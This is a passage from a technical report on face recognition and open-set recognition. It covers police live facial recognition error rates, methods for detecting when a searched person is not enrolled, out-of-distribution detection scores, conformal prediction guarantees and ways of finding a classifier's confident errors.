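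Pangelinan and colleagues cite three earlier studies as reporting false positive identification rates (FPIRs) above 20% when the probe, the gallery or both are of poor quality. One of them, *When Probe and Gallery Are Low Quality* (Pangelinan, King and Bowyer, 2026), examines the case in which both are poor and reports lower accuracy and larger differences between demographic groups.

### Rates that depend on the denominator

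Published error rates can mislead as much as scores. Police in Western Australia tested live face recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026, using cameras on or near marked vans to compare passers-by with an alert list. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* page reports nine incorrect alerts among 1,380,882 faces scanned, a rate of 0.00065%. It also reports 292 alerts overall, so 3.1% of them were wrong. The force says it used a conservative threshold, and all nine wrong matches must have scored above it.

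Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* gives the police figures for the first three months. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reports similar results from 38 deployments in England.

| Trial | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong, per face | Wrong, per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
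| Western Australia, first three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Essex | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |

Both rates are correct. A passer-by who is not on the list can use the rate per face, about one wrong alert in 153,000 scans for the whole Australian trial. An officer who has just received an alert needs the rate per alert, about one in 32, or 3.1%. Because that rate is based on only nine errors, its 95% interval runs from about 1.4% to 5.8%, and the fall from 3.8% to 3.1% could easily be chance.

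Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* calls 0.00065% a false match rate (FMR). But the system compared each face with everyone on the alert list, so the rate per comparison must be far lower. If the list held 5,000 people, the FMR would be about one in 770 million. The published rate is closer to a false positive identification rate (FPIR), since very few passers-by can have been on the list.

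The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many of the people scanned are on the list. At the Perth Royal Show, the system scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, about one for every 15,000 faces. Elsewhere it produced one for every 4,200, so a smaller share of people at the show were probably on the list. At the trial's average rate of false alerts per face, the show would have had one or two false alerts, about 10% of its total. The police did not publish the actual number of false alerts at the show.

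Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reports that Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia wanted to judge the system instead by how many of the 122 people arrested were eventually convicted. If half were not, he said, the error rate would be 50%. But a court can acquit someone whom the system identified correctly, so this measure could count correct identifications as errors. It would also leave out people whom officers stopped because of a false alert but did not arrest. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that officers questioned someone after each of the nine wrong alerts, but that none of the alerts led to an arrest.

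*A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, suggests that police should publish false alerts as a share of both scans and alerts, along with the interventions that followed and any serious errors discovered later. With those figures, the public would understand false alerts much better, but not misses. Nobody knows how many people on the Australian list walked past the cameras without triggering an alert. The police could estimate this by adding volunteers to the list and having them walk past, as the National Physical Laboratory did when it tested Corsight's software.

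## Detecting that the right person is not enrolled

A detective searching for an unknown man usually doesn't know whether the man is in the gallery. If he isn't, every candidate is the wrong person, so it would help to know this before anyone reviews the list. Pangelinan and colleagues know of no standard way to check, and they note that some systems in use may return the top candidate without checking.

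A check can reject a mate-present search and lose a lead, or accept a mate-absent search and put forward a stranger. Researchers therefore measure the share of mate-present searches a check accepts and the share of mate-absent searches it rejects. They often run equal numbers of both and report the average of the two shares as the check's accuracy.

### Setting a threshold

The simplest check is a threshold on the highest score. An operator can choose the threshold by running trial searches for people known not to be in the gallery and sorting the top score from each search. With 1,000 such searches and a target FPIR of 1%, the threshold goes just above the eleventh-highest score, so that ten searches still return a candidate.

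An operator who also runs mate-present trials can balance the two kinds of error. One option is to set the threshold at the equal error rate, where the system wrongly rejects mate-present searches at the same rate as it wrongly accepts mate-absent ones. Another is to use the threshold with the highest accuracy. Pangelinan and colleagues found that the two thresholds gave almost the same results for sharp probes. For probes shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, the most accurate threshold was at most 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the equal-error threshold, and in one gallery it accepted only 46% of mate-present searches.

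Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, argue that a threshold on raw scores works much better for verification than for open-set identification, where the person may not be enrolled. They cite an earlier test in which a commercial algorithm with a simple threshold verified identities perfectly but performed poorly in open-set identification.

### Modelling the closest strangers

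A single threshold treats all enrolled people alike, although some have many lookalikes and others have few. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample, can account for this difference. It suits the problem because a wrong top candidate is the stranger with the highest score among many.

Scheirer and colleagues developed several such models for recognition systems from 2011 onwards. According to Pangelinan and colleagues, the models describe the tail of the score distribution, where the most extreme scores lie, and estimate the probability that a top match is the right person and not a stranger.

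Günther and colleagues tested a later model, the extreme value machine. It works with the distance between two embeddings, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. For each gallery photo, the model finds the closest photos of other people and, in its original form, halves their distances to locate the midpoints between that person and the nearest strangers. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a curve that extreme value theory predicts for the smallest values in a sample. The fitted curve gives the probability that a probe at distance *d* belongs with the photo:

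Ψ(*d*) = exp(−(*d* / *λ*)^*κ*)

The number *λ* is larger when the nearest strangers are further away, and *κ* sets how sharply the probability falls with distance.

Suppose *κ* is 4 for both Ana's photo and Ben's, but *λ* is 0.30 for Ana and 0.15 for Ben, who has close lookalikes. A probe with a similarity of 0.80 to Ana's photo is at a distance of 0.20, which gives a probability of 82%. The same similarity to Ben's photo gives 4%. A cut-off of 50% would accept the match with Ana and reject the one with Ben, so each person in effect has their own similarity threshold.

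Günther and colleagues used Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs taken in varied conditions. They enrolled 602 people in the gallery, with three photos each. The probe images showed these people and two groups of people who were not enrolled. The first group was 1,070 people who appeared in the training set but not in the gallery, as airport staff might in a watchlist system. The second was 4,096 people who appeared in neither.

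The researchers compared three methods on the same embeddings. A threshold on cosine similarity worked well when everyone in the probe photos was enrolled, but not when some were strangers. Linear discriminant analysis, which learns to emphasise differences between people over differences between photos of one person, rejected strangers from the training set very well but did poorly on new ones. The extreme value machine performed about equally well on both groups of strangers.

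The result for linear discriminant analysis is a warning about any method that learns from examples of strangers, because it may work on those strangers and still fail on new ones. The evidence for the extreme value machine is encouraging, but it is old and comes from a small gallery whose photos were also in the training set. The model also doesn't correct for poor probes. Blurring the probe moves it further from Ben's photo but doesn't change his curve, which depends on the enrolled photos, so the probability falls.

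### Training a network to reject strangers

Developers can also prepare the network itself for open-set searches by changing its loss function, the penalty that training tries to reduce. *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (2023) compares three losses that use faces of people outside the gallery as negative examples. Such losses are meant to make the network respond to strangers with low confidence.

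Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025), in *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, simulate searches during training. They split each batch of training images into a small gallery and a set of probes, leave some probes with no match in the gallery, and penalise the network for giving those probes high scores. At a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1%, the miss rate of their system, which combines face, body shape and gait, was 34.3% lower than an earlier version's. They had also replaced most of the system's other parts, so the improvement can't be credited to the new training alone.

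Pangelinan and colleagues object that developers cannot easily collect a representative set of strangers, because the strangers who appear when a system is in use are people who were not in its training data. A police force also depends on its supplier for this kind of solution, whereas it could add some other checks to its existing software.

### Where the candidate's other photos rank

In 2025, Bhatta and colleagues proposed a check that uses ranks instead of scores and requires a gallery with several photos of each person. Suppose one of Ben's photos comes first in a search. The system then finds the ranks of his three other photos in the full sorted list. If the probe shows Ben, they should be near the top, perhaps 2nd, 3rd and 6th. If it shows a stranger who happens to have the same expression as Ben in one photo, the others might be 40th, 300th and 2,000th. A small neural network takes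 the three ranks and labels the search mate-present or mate-absent.

To train this classifier, the researchers searched for each person twice, once with four of the person's older photos in the gallery and once without them. They used mugshots and limited each gallery to people of the same sex and ethnic group as the probe, because known false arrests involved people from the same group. They set aside a fifth of the results for testing. They trained a separate classifier for each demographic group and each type of image damage.

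In the main comparison, on Black men with the AdaFace algorithm, the classifier was right for 97.7% of searches with original probes and 93.3% with probes reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. Thresholding was right for about 71% in both cases. The supplement by Bhatta and colleagues lists almost identical classifier results for a different algorithm, TransFace, and 98.1% and 95.7% for AdaFace, so the main comparison may be mislabeled, but the classifier appears to be far more accurate than thresholding either way.

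But the comparison is unfair to thresholding. The researchers set the threshold for an FPIR of one in 10,000, while they trained the classifier for accuracy on equal numbers of mate-present and mate-absent searches. A strict threshold misses many mates to avoid false positives, and accuracy counts both errors equally. If the threshold met its target in the test, an accuracy of 71% means it accepted only about 43% of mate-present searches.

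A better-chosen threshold can be much more accurate. On sharp mugshots of Black men from the same collection, also with AdaFace, Pangelinan and colleagues' fixed threshold was at least 99.4% accurate. The two studies used different galleries, but the result suggests that the 71% mostly reflects where Bhatta and colleagues put the threshold. The gap between thresholding and the rank classifier was also much smaller in their supplementary tests. Thresholding reached 94.2% and the rank classifier 97.1% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, and 85.3% and 88.7% on a set with faces turned to the side.

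Another competing method, CAFace, combines a person's enrolled photos to produce a better match score. It reached only 87.1% on original probes, but it reached 93.5% on low-resolution probes, slightly above the rank classifier's 93.3%. Ranks therefore have no clear advantage over well-combined scores for very small faces.

The classifier also needs a good face matcher, the software that produces and compares the embeddings. With FaceNet, an older matcher, accuracy on Black men fell from 93.5% with original probes to 54.1% with low-resolution ones, which is close to chance. Even with AdaFace, accuracy on low-resolution probes was 95.7% for Black men but 86.2% for White women. The study had about 4,500 Black men to search for and about 1,000 White women, so a shortage of training examples might explain part of the difference.

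More photos per person improve the results. With AdaFace on original probes of Black men, accuracy was 90.9% with one extra photo of the top candidate, 96.6% with two, 98.1% with three and 98.8% with five. The check is impossible if the top candidate has only one photo on file, which may be the case for someone arrested only once.

Bhatta and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid tuning a threshold, but they trained a separate classifier for each type of image damage. A police force would have to work out how a probe was damaged before choosing a classifier, and real probes may not fit any of the types.

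### When ten matchers return the same person

Pangelinan and colleagues' agreement rule needs neither extra photos nor a trained classifier. Ten matchers search the same gallery, and the system accepts the top candidate only if all ten return the same person. If the person being searched for is enrolled, their photo should come first in every search, whereas the closest stranger can vary between matchers because each arranges faces differently.

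The ten matchers were versions of AdaFace with the same design and training images, differing only in the random numbers that training started from. For sharp mate-present probes, they nearly always returned the same person. For sharp mate-absent probes, they returned about four different people on average. When probes were reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, the averages were roughly three people for mate-present probes and five for mate-absent ones, a smaller but still useful difference.

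The researchers tested the rule in 36 scenarios, combining nine galleries with four levels of probe quality. Five galleries held between 2,500 and 12,500 Black men with two photos each, and four held 12,926 men with one to four photos each. The probes were sharp, blurred, or reduced to 18 × 18 or 14 × 14 pixels.

They compared the rule with two thresholds. The fixed threshold was 0.495, which they had set using sharp images. The ideal threshold was set at the equal error rate for each scenario, which requires knowing the correct answers. The table gives the results for the gallery with four photos of each man.

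| Check | Mate-present accepted: sharp | 18 × 18 | 14 × 14 | Mate-absent rejected: sharp | 18 × 18 | 14 × 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of ten matchers | 100% | 88.6% | 36.9% | 94.1% | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| Ideal threshold | 99.8% | 91.6% | 66.7% | 99.8% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| Fixed threshold | 99.8% | 43.7% | 1.7% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |

The other galleries gave similar results. At 14 × 14 pixels, the agreement rule accepted 28% to 46% of mate-present searches and rejected 97% to 98% of mate-absent searches. The fixed threshold accepted only 0.6% to 1.7% of mate-present searches. The ideal threshold accepted 63% to 72% of mate-present searches but rejected only 62% to 72% of mate-absent searches.

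On sharp probes, the ideal threshold was more accurate than the agreement rule by 2.5 to 4 points, and even the fixed threshold beat it in every gallery. Nearly all of the rule's errors on these probes were mate-absent searches in which all ten matchers returned the same lookalike. This happened in about 6% to 8% of mate-absent searches, whereas the fixed threshold wrongly accepted at most 0.3%. One sentence in the paper wrongly attributes these errors to mate-absent searches in which the matchers disagree, but the rule correctly rejects the candidate in those searches.

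On degraded probes, the agreement rule's accuracy was within 1.3 points of the ideal threshold's. But the researchers had chosen the ideal threshold to balance the two errors, so it was not the most accurate one possible. In the four-photo gallery at 14 × 14 pixels, the most accurate threshold scored 69.3% and the agreement rule 67.5%. The rule's main advantage is that its user doesn't need to know the quality of the probes in advance.

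The comparison also set ten matchers against one, since each threshold used only one matcher's scores. A threshold on the combined scores of all ten might have performed better. *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification* (2026) describes a related approach that combines scores from several existing models of traits such as face and gait. It builds a profile of each enrolled person from comparisons within the gallery, then uses the profile to weigh the scores and decide whether to accept the match.

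The agreement rule has no score threshold, but adding matchers has much the same effect as raising one. In the four-photo gallery, the rule rejected 65% of sharp mate-absent probes with two matchers, 85% with four and 94% with ten. At 14 × 14 pixels, however, the share of mate-present searches it accepted fell from 60% with two matchers to 47% with four and 37% with ten.

An operator could instead relax the rule and accept a search if the ten matchers return at most, say, three different people. The researchers found that no single limit worked for every image quality, because a very poor mate-present probe can produce as many different candidates as a sharp mate-absent one.

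### When few searches have a mate

These accuracy figures give equal weight to mate-present and mate-absent searches, but in practice mates may be much rarer. *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (2018) notes that most faces on surveillance cameras belong to nobody in the gallery. The earlier formula for the chance that a hit is correct applies here too, with a term *c* added to allow for mate-present searches that return a stranger:

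share correct = *s* × *A* × *c* / [*s* × *A* + (1 − *s*) × *F*]

Here *s* is the share of searches with a mate in the gallery, *A* is the share of mate-present searches accepted, and *F* is the share of mate-absent searches accepted. A search can return the wrong person even when a mate is in the gallery, so *c* is the share of accepted mate-present searches that return the right person. At 14 × 14 pixels, *c* was at least 97% for the agreement rule and 66% to 84% for the ideal threshold.

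The table applies the formula to 1,000 searches of the four-photo gallery, of which 100 have a mate. Its figures were calculated for this report from the published rates, and Pangelinan and colleagues do not report them.

| Probe and check | Accepted with a mate | Accepted without a mate | Accepted candidates who are the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14, agreement rule | 37 | 17 | About 66% |
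| 14 × 14, ideal threshold | 67 | 300 | 12% to 15% |
| Sharp, agreement rule | 100 | 53 | 65% |
| Sharp, ideal threshold | 100 | 2 | 98% |
| Sharp, fixed threshold | 100 | 3 | 97% |

With very poor probes, a candidate who passes the agreement rule is much more likely to be the right person than one who passes the ideal threshold. The two checks were almost equally accurate in the balanced test, but the threshold's many false positives matter more when nine in ten searches are for people who aren't enrolled. With sharp probes, the agreement rule does worse. About a third of the candidates who pass it are strangers, compared with about 3% of those who pass an ordinary fixed threshold.

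An operator who expected few mates would choose a stricter threshold than the one that gives the equal error rate. The most accurate threshold for 14 × 14 probes accepted 52% of mate-present searches and rejected 87% of mate-absent ones. If one search in ten had a mate, at most 30% of the candidates accepted at that threshold would be correct. An even stricter threshold might do as well as the agreement rule. Researchers could test this by setting the threshold to reject 98% of mate-absent searches, as the agreement rule does, and comparing how many mates each check keeps.

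A user may also mistake a rejection for proof that the person is not enrolled. In the 1,000 searches with 14 × 14 probes, the agreement rule would reject 63 of the 100 searches for enrolled people and 883 of the 900 searches for people who were not enrolled. About 7% of the rejected searches would be for enrolled people, compared with 10% of all searches, so a rejection hardly changes the odds that the person is enrolled. With sharp probes, the rule rejected almost no searches for enrolled people, so a rejection is strong evidence that the person is not enrolled.

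### Real cameras and national galleries

Neither the rank classifier nor the agreement rule has been tested much on real surveillance footage. Pangelinan and colleagues started with good mugshots and applied one kind of damage at a time, whereas street footage often has several flaws at once. Bhatta and colleagues included otherwise controlled photographs of volunteers actually wearing sunglasses, on which their classifier was right about 95% of the time with AdaFace.

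Pangelinan and colleagues introduced the agreement rule in June 2026 at a biometrics workshop of CVPR, a computer vision conference. They say their earlier experiments found smaller differences between demographic groups with the rule than with two fixed thresholds. The later study cannot show whether this holds across its wider range of conditions, because its 36 scenarios included only Black men.

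Ten matchers trained on the same images may also share weaknesses. If the training set contains few people from some group, all ten could confuse the same two members of it, and their agreement would make a false match look more reliable than it is. Matchers with different designs and training data might be less likely to agree on the wrong person, but also less likely to agree on the right one. The researchers have not tested such a mixture.

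The largest gallery held about 13,000 people, compared with 12 million in NIST's largest tests. When the researchers enlarged the gallery from 2,500 to 12,500 men, the agreement rule accepted 33% of mate-present searches at 14 × 14 pixels instead of 46%, and rejected slightly more mate-absent ones. The gain on mate-absent searches may not continue at national scale, because a gallery of millions is more likely to contain a twin or another very close lookalike whom every matcher ranks first. Pangelinan and colleagues identify this as the situation in which the rule could lose its advantage.

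Real galleries also hold one photo for some people and dozens for others. The agreement rule works with a single photo, but at 14 × 14 pixels it accepted 28% of mate-present searches with one photo per person and 37% with four. The rule also needs a template from each of its ten matchers for every enrolled photo, so a gallery of 19 million photos would need 190 million templates.

An agency could test a check on its own gallery by adapting Bhatta and colleagues' design. It would search with realistic probes of people whose identities it knows, then hide all their records and repeat the searches. The first round would measure how many mates the check rejects, and the second how many strangers it accepts.

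## Detecting unfamiliar objects and finding blind spots

A classifier whose only classes are dog, cat and horse will eventually receive a photo of a fox. Developers can add a detector that rejects unfamiliar photos as they arrive. They can also search, ideally before release, for kinds of photo that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. Rejecting a photo prevents one error but leaves the gap in the classifier's coverage, whereas developers can learn from a search which classes or training photos to add.

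### Open-space risk

Training photos fill only part of the space of possible embeddings. In 2013, Scheirer and colleagues defined open-space risk as the risk of giving a known label to something far from the training examples. Bendale and Boult (2015) point out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that this definition does not specify how to measure distance, or in which space.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a comparison of about 40 detection methods, adapt the idea into a formula that needs no distance. In simpler notation, it is:

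open-space risk = *F* / (*F* + *A*)

*F* is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as known, and *A* is the share of familiar images it accepts. With *F* at 70% and *A* at 95%, the risk is 42%, meaning that 42% of the accepted images would be unfamiliar if the two kinds of image were equally common.

A dog detector could bring open-space risk close to zero by accepting only a few very typical dogs, but it would then be useless. Researchers therefore try to minimise open-set risk. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) explains that this combines open-space risk with the loss of accuracy on known classes.

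### Four ways to score a photo

Most detectors reduce a photo to one number and compare it with a threshold. The simplest number is the maximum softmax share, the percentage that the classifier gives its top answer. It fails in the earlier example because a dog with logits of 4, 2 and 1 and a fox with logits of 3, 1 and 0 both get 84.4% for "dog".

The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

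energy score = log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ⱼ is the logit of class *j*. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the softmax shares unchanged but raises the energy score by 1. (Papers usually define energy as the negative of this number.)

Another method measures how far the photo is from the training examples:

*d*ₖ(*x*) = |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₍ₖ₎)|

Here *f*(*x*) is the embedding of photo *x*, and *x*₍ₖ₎ is its *k*-th nearest training photo. A large distance suggests an unfamiliar object. The operator has to store the embeddings of the training photos and search them for every new photo.

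Bendale and Boult's method, OpenMax, adds "unknown" to the list of classes. For each class, it averages the logits of the training photos that the network classified correctly. It then fits a Weibull curve, the kind used in the extreme value machine, to the largest distances between those photos and their average. For a new photo, the curve gives *W*ⱼ, the probability that the photo is an outlier for class *j*. OpenMax moves part of the class's logit to "unknown":

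new logit of class *j* = *z*ⱼ × (1 − *r*ⱼ*W*ⱼ)

logit of "unknown" = Σⱼ *z*ⱼ*r*ⱼ*W*ⱼ

The factor *r*ⱼ is largest for the top class and zero for all but the top few. Softmax then converts the new logits into shares. (The algorithm printed in the paper has 1 − *W*ⱼ in place of *W*ⱼ, which would penalise photos close to the average, but the text describes the version given here.)

Suppose *r* is 1 for "dog" and 0 for the other classes, and the outlier probability is 5% for the dog photo and 80% for the fox photo. The fox photo's logits then become 0.6 for dog, 1 for cat, 0 for horse and 2.4 for unknown.

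| Score | Dog photo | Fox photo |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax share | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Energy score | 4.17 | 3.17 |
| OpenMax share for "unknown" | 2.2% | 66.6% |

An energy threshold of 3.5 would accept the dog and reject the fox, and OpenMax would also reject the fox. But these results depend on the fox's lower logits and its distance from the average dog. A fox with logits of 4, 2 and 1 would get the same energy score as the dog.

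Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 photos of known classes, 15,000 photos of unknown classes and 15,000 artificial patterns designed to fool networks. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than the best softmax threshold did, or about 4% of the total. It did especially well on the artificial patterns, which few ordinary users would submit.

### Why similar unknowns are the hard case

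A method can limit open-space risk, the risk of assigning a known class to an input far from the training data, and still label a fox as a dog, because the fox may not be far from that data. Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax limits this risk, but they warn that it may accept an unknown type of shark whose logits resemble those of a known one.

Ordinary training may not teach a network to distinguish foxes from dogs, because the network can separate dogs from cats and horses using features that foxes share with dogs, such as a long muzzle. The embeddings of foxes and dogs then overlap. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) identifies this overlap as a common cause of overconfidence. If a fox and a dog have the same embedding, no score calculated from it can tell them apart.

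Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes to measure how well unfamiliar images can be detected. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image is scored as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| Method | Similar unknowns | Dissimilar unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76.0% | 85.2% |
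| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Nearest training examples | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| OpenMax | 74.8% | 89.3% |
| Best for similar unknowns | 82.2% | 96.1% |

Energy, distance and OpenMax all beat softmax on dissimilar unknowns, but none beat it on similar ones. The best result for similar unknowns came from combining a newer score, ASH, with training on artificially altered images.

The gap between the two columns is partly a result of the grouping, because the researchers sorted the ImageNet test sets by how difficult detectors found them. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence in *Open-Set Recognition*. They chose unknown classes by their distance from the known ones in ImageNet's tree of categories, and AUROC was still five to six points lower for the closer classes.

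Detectors also reject familiar objects that look unusual, so a threshold strict enough to reject foxes as unknown may also reject blurred dogs. When Zhang and colleagues added drawings, corrupted images and newly collected photos of the known classes, softmax's AUROC for similar unknowns fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Most other methods also lost more than ten points.

Zhang and colleagues found that training on examples of unknown objects helps mainly when the unknown objects the system later encounters resemble those examples. Linear discriminant analysis had the same weakness with strangers' faces.

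### Better classifiers and better rejection

Vaze and colleagues argue that a more accurate ordinary classifier is also better at rejecting unknowns. On small standard benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting unknowns was 0.95. Across different types of network on ImageNet, it was 0.88 for unknowns similar to the known classes and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

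Longer training, more varied images and similar measures raised a simple classifier's AUROC on one benchmark from 57.7% to 82.7%, without changing how it rejected unknowns. With the same improvements, a specialised open-set method had almost the same average result as a simple threshold on the largest logit. Some of the apparent progress in specialised methods may therefore have come from better general training.

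Later results fit this pattern less well. Zhang and colleagues tested two transformers, a newer type of network, that were about five percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50 on known classes but not clearly better at rejecting unknown ones. They suspect that many of the scores used for rejection suit older networks better. DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled images, did reject unknowns better than a conventionally trained network of the same type.

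Average results can also hide the most dangerous errors. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) measured how often a detector accepted unknown images to which a classifier had given at least 90% confidence. On aircraft types, replacing ResNet-50 with DINOv2 raised the share of known aircraft that the system correctly named and accepted from 10.1% to 49.5%, but it also raised the share of high-confidence unknowns that the system accepted from 48.4% to 86.9%.

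The ResNet-50 system's lower error rate may partly reflect a stricter setting, since it accepted and correctly named so few known aircraft. Even so, the result is a good reason not to infer safety from accuracy. A better classifier usually ranks unknown objects better on average, especially within one family of networks, but it can also give higher scores to the unknowns it gets wrong.

Chen and colleagues propose checking whether the predicted class has enough evidence of its own. Their detector checks, for example, whether the photo is close to that class's training examples and whether another class is almost as close. On 500 ImageNet classes, it rejected 23.8% of known images and accepted 33.6% of high-confidence unknowns. A softmax threshold rejected 26.3% of known images and accepted 76.3% of high-confidence unknowns. On aircraft, the detector accepted only 7.1% of high-confidence unknowns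 but rejected 69.8% of known images.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Progress on similar unknowns has been slow. The best method in the 2023 comparison had an average AUROC of 82.2% on the two test sets that OpenOOD uses for similar unknowns. In *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), the best combination of scores for one network averages 85.0% on the same sets. The two results come from different networks, so part of this small gain may not come from the detectors.

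The same paper also shows that a standard score can fail badly on an unsuitable network. The energy score's AUROC was 52.6% for dissimilar unknowns, barely better than guessing, while maximum softmax reached 82.3%. Developers therefore need to test a detector on the network they will use.

*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a similar contrast between test sets. Its new score had an error rate of 70.0% on SSB-hard, whose unknown images resemble the known ones, and 15.2% on iNaturalist, whose plant photos are easier to detect as unknown. Papers define this error rate, FPR95, in two ways. Some use it for the share of unknown images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of known ones. OpenOOD uses it for the share of known images rejected when the detector catches 95% of unknown ones.

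A harder test came from labelling errors in ImageNet itself. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from its validation set that showed none of the 1,000 listed classes, although each had been labelled as one of them. One showed a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". With thresholds set to accept 95% of known images, every combination of classifier and detector they tested also accepted at least 51% of these unknowns. The best conventional classifier accepted 64.4%.

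These images had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet, so detectors would probably do better on typical unknowns. But these images are the cases in which a wrong name looks plausible and a user is least likely to notice the mistake.

Vision-language models can compare an image with names outside the user's list. One approach adds negative labels, names of things that the user doesn't want to accept, and calculates the share of similarity that falls on the known names:

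share = Σ exp(*s*ₖ / *τ*) / [Σ exp(*s*ₖ / *τ*) + Σ exp(*s*ₙ / *τ*)]

Here *s*ₖ and *s*ₙ are the image's cosine similarities to the known and negative names, and *τ* is a constant, usually 0.01. If "dog" has a similarity of 0.30 and the negative label "fox" has 0.31, the known share is 27%, ignoring other names. Without "fox" or a similar negative label, the detector would probably accept the image as a dog.

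NegLabel, an early version, chose the negative names least similar to the known ones, which tends to exclude close relatives such as the fox. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) revises the selection and reports an AUROC of 96.7% on images of textures, but 80.2% on SSB-hard. Unknown objects that resemble known ones therefore remain difficult to detect, even with a much larger vocabulary.

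Chatbots that answer questions about images also struggle to reject every option when none is correct. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested 27 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash, on questions with "None of the above" as one of five answers. When that was the correct answer, even the strongest models chose it only about half the time. Five human annotators chose it considerably more reliably, although they were no better at recognising what was in the images. Newer models may do better.

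### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible names instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right name. The developer first takes *n* labelled photos that the classifier did not train on and gives each a score, such as 1 minus the softmax share of its correct name. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position *k*:

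*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and *α* is the error rate the developer will accept. With 2,000 photos and an error rate of 5%, *k* is 1,901. If the 1,901st score is 0.90, the set for a new photo includes every name with a softmax share of at least 10%. For the dog photo, whose shares were 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, the set is "dog" and "cat".

The guarantee is:

P(correct name is in the set) ≥ 1 − *α*

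The proof requires the new photo and the 2,000 calibration photos to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new photo's score is then equally likely to take any of the 2,001 positions in the ranking, so the chance that it falls in the first 1,901 is 1,901/2,001, or just over 95%. The proof doesn't require the classifier to be accurate or its softmax shares to be calibrated, but a poor classifier produces larger sets.

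Random samples from one collection are exchangeable, but photos from a new camera or country may not be exchangeable with them. The 95% guarantee is also an average over all photos, so if photos of cows on a beach at night are rare enough, the set could omit "cow" for every one of them without breaking the guarantee.

The guarantee fails completely for the fox. Its softmax shares match the dog's, so it gets the same set, "dog" and "cat", and no set can contain "fox" because that label isn't on the list. If a fifth of new photos show foxes and the sets still cover 95% of the others, overall coverage falls to 76%.

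Adding foxes to the calibration photos wouldn't fix this while "fox" is missing from the list of names. If foxes made up a fifth of those photos, the method could not reach 95% coverage even if it returned all three names every time. Adding "none of these" to the list can restore the guarantee, but only if the unknown objects used for calibration are exchangeable with those that appear later.

Developers can also use the same step to choose a detector's threshold. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,000 background images to set a similarity threshold. At most 5% of new background images should exceed it for any name on the paper's list. A developer could similarly limit how many familiar photos a detector rejects. Neither guarantee limits how many foxes the detector will miss.

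### Searching for confident errors

Run-time scores miss many of the errors that matter most, so developers also need to look for them. Researchers call a model's confident errors "unknown unknowns". *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) traces them to mismatches between the training data and the cases that arise in use. Since the model's confidence cannot reveal these errors, someone has to check its answers.

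Their method makes that checking more efficient. It groups inputs by their features and the model's confidence, and a person labels a few from each group. The method then concentrates on groups where errors have turned up, while still sampling others.

Suppose a classifier gives 10,000 confident answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer can check 500. A random sample would contain about five errors. Now suppose software sorts the answers into 20 groups of 500, with all the errors in one group. If the reviewer checks ten answers per group, 200 in total, there is about an 89% chance of finding at least one error. If an error is found, spending the other 300 checks on that group brings the total to about 62 errors. If the errors were spread evenly across the groups, this method would find no more than a random sample.

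Lakkaraju and colleagues report that their method worked across several applications and causes of error, but they designed it for systematic errors, which tend to cluster. The method searches only the inputs it is given. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost instead used a game called Beat the Machine, which rewarded people for finding examples that a model would get wrong with high confidence. Players could bring in examples that the developers had never collected.

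### Finding weak subgroups automatically

If a developer has a large set of labelled test images, software can look for groups with unusually high error rates. *Domino* (2022) converts the images into embeddings that place pictures and text in the same space, then forms groups whose members look alike and share a pattern of errors. The shared space lets it describe a group in words, such as "cows on a beach". It needs only the model's outputs, so an outside auditor could use it on a commercial service.

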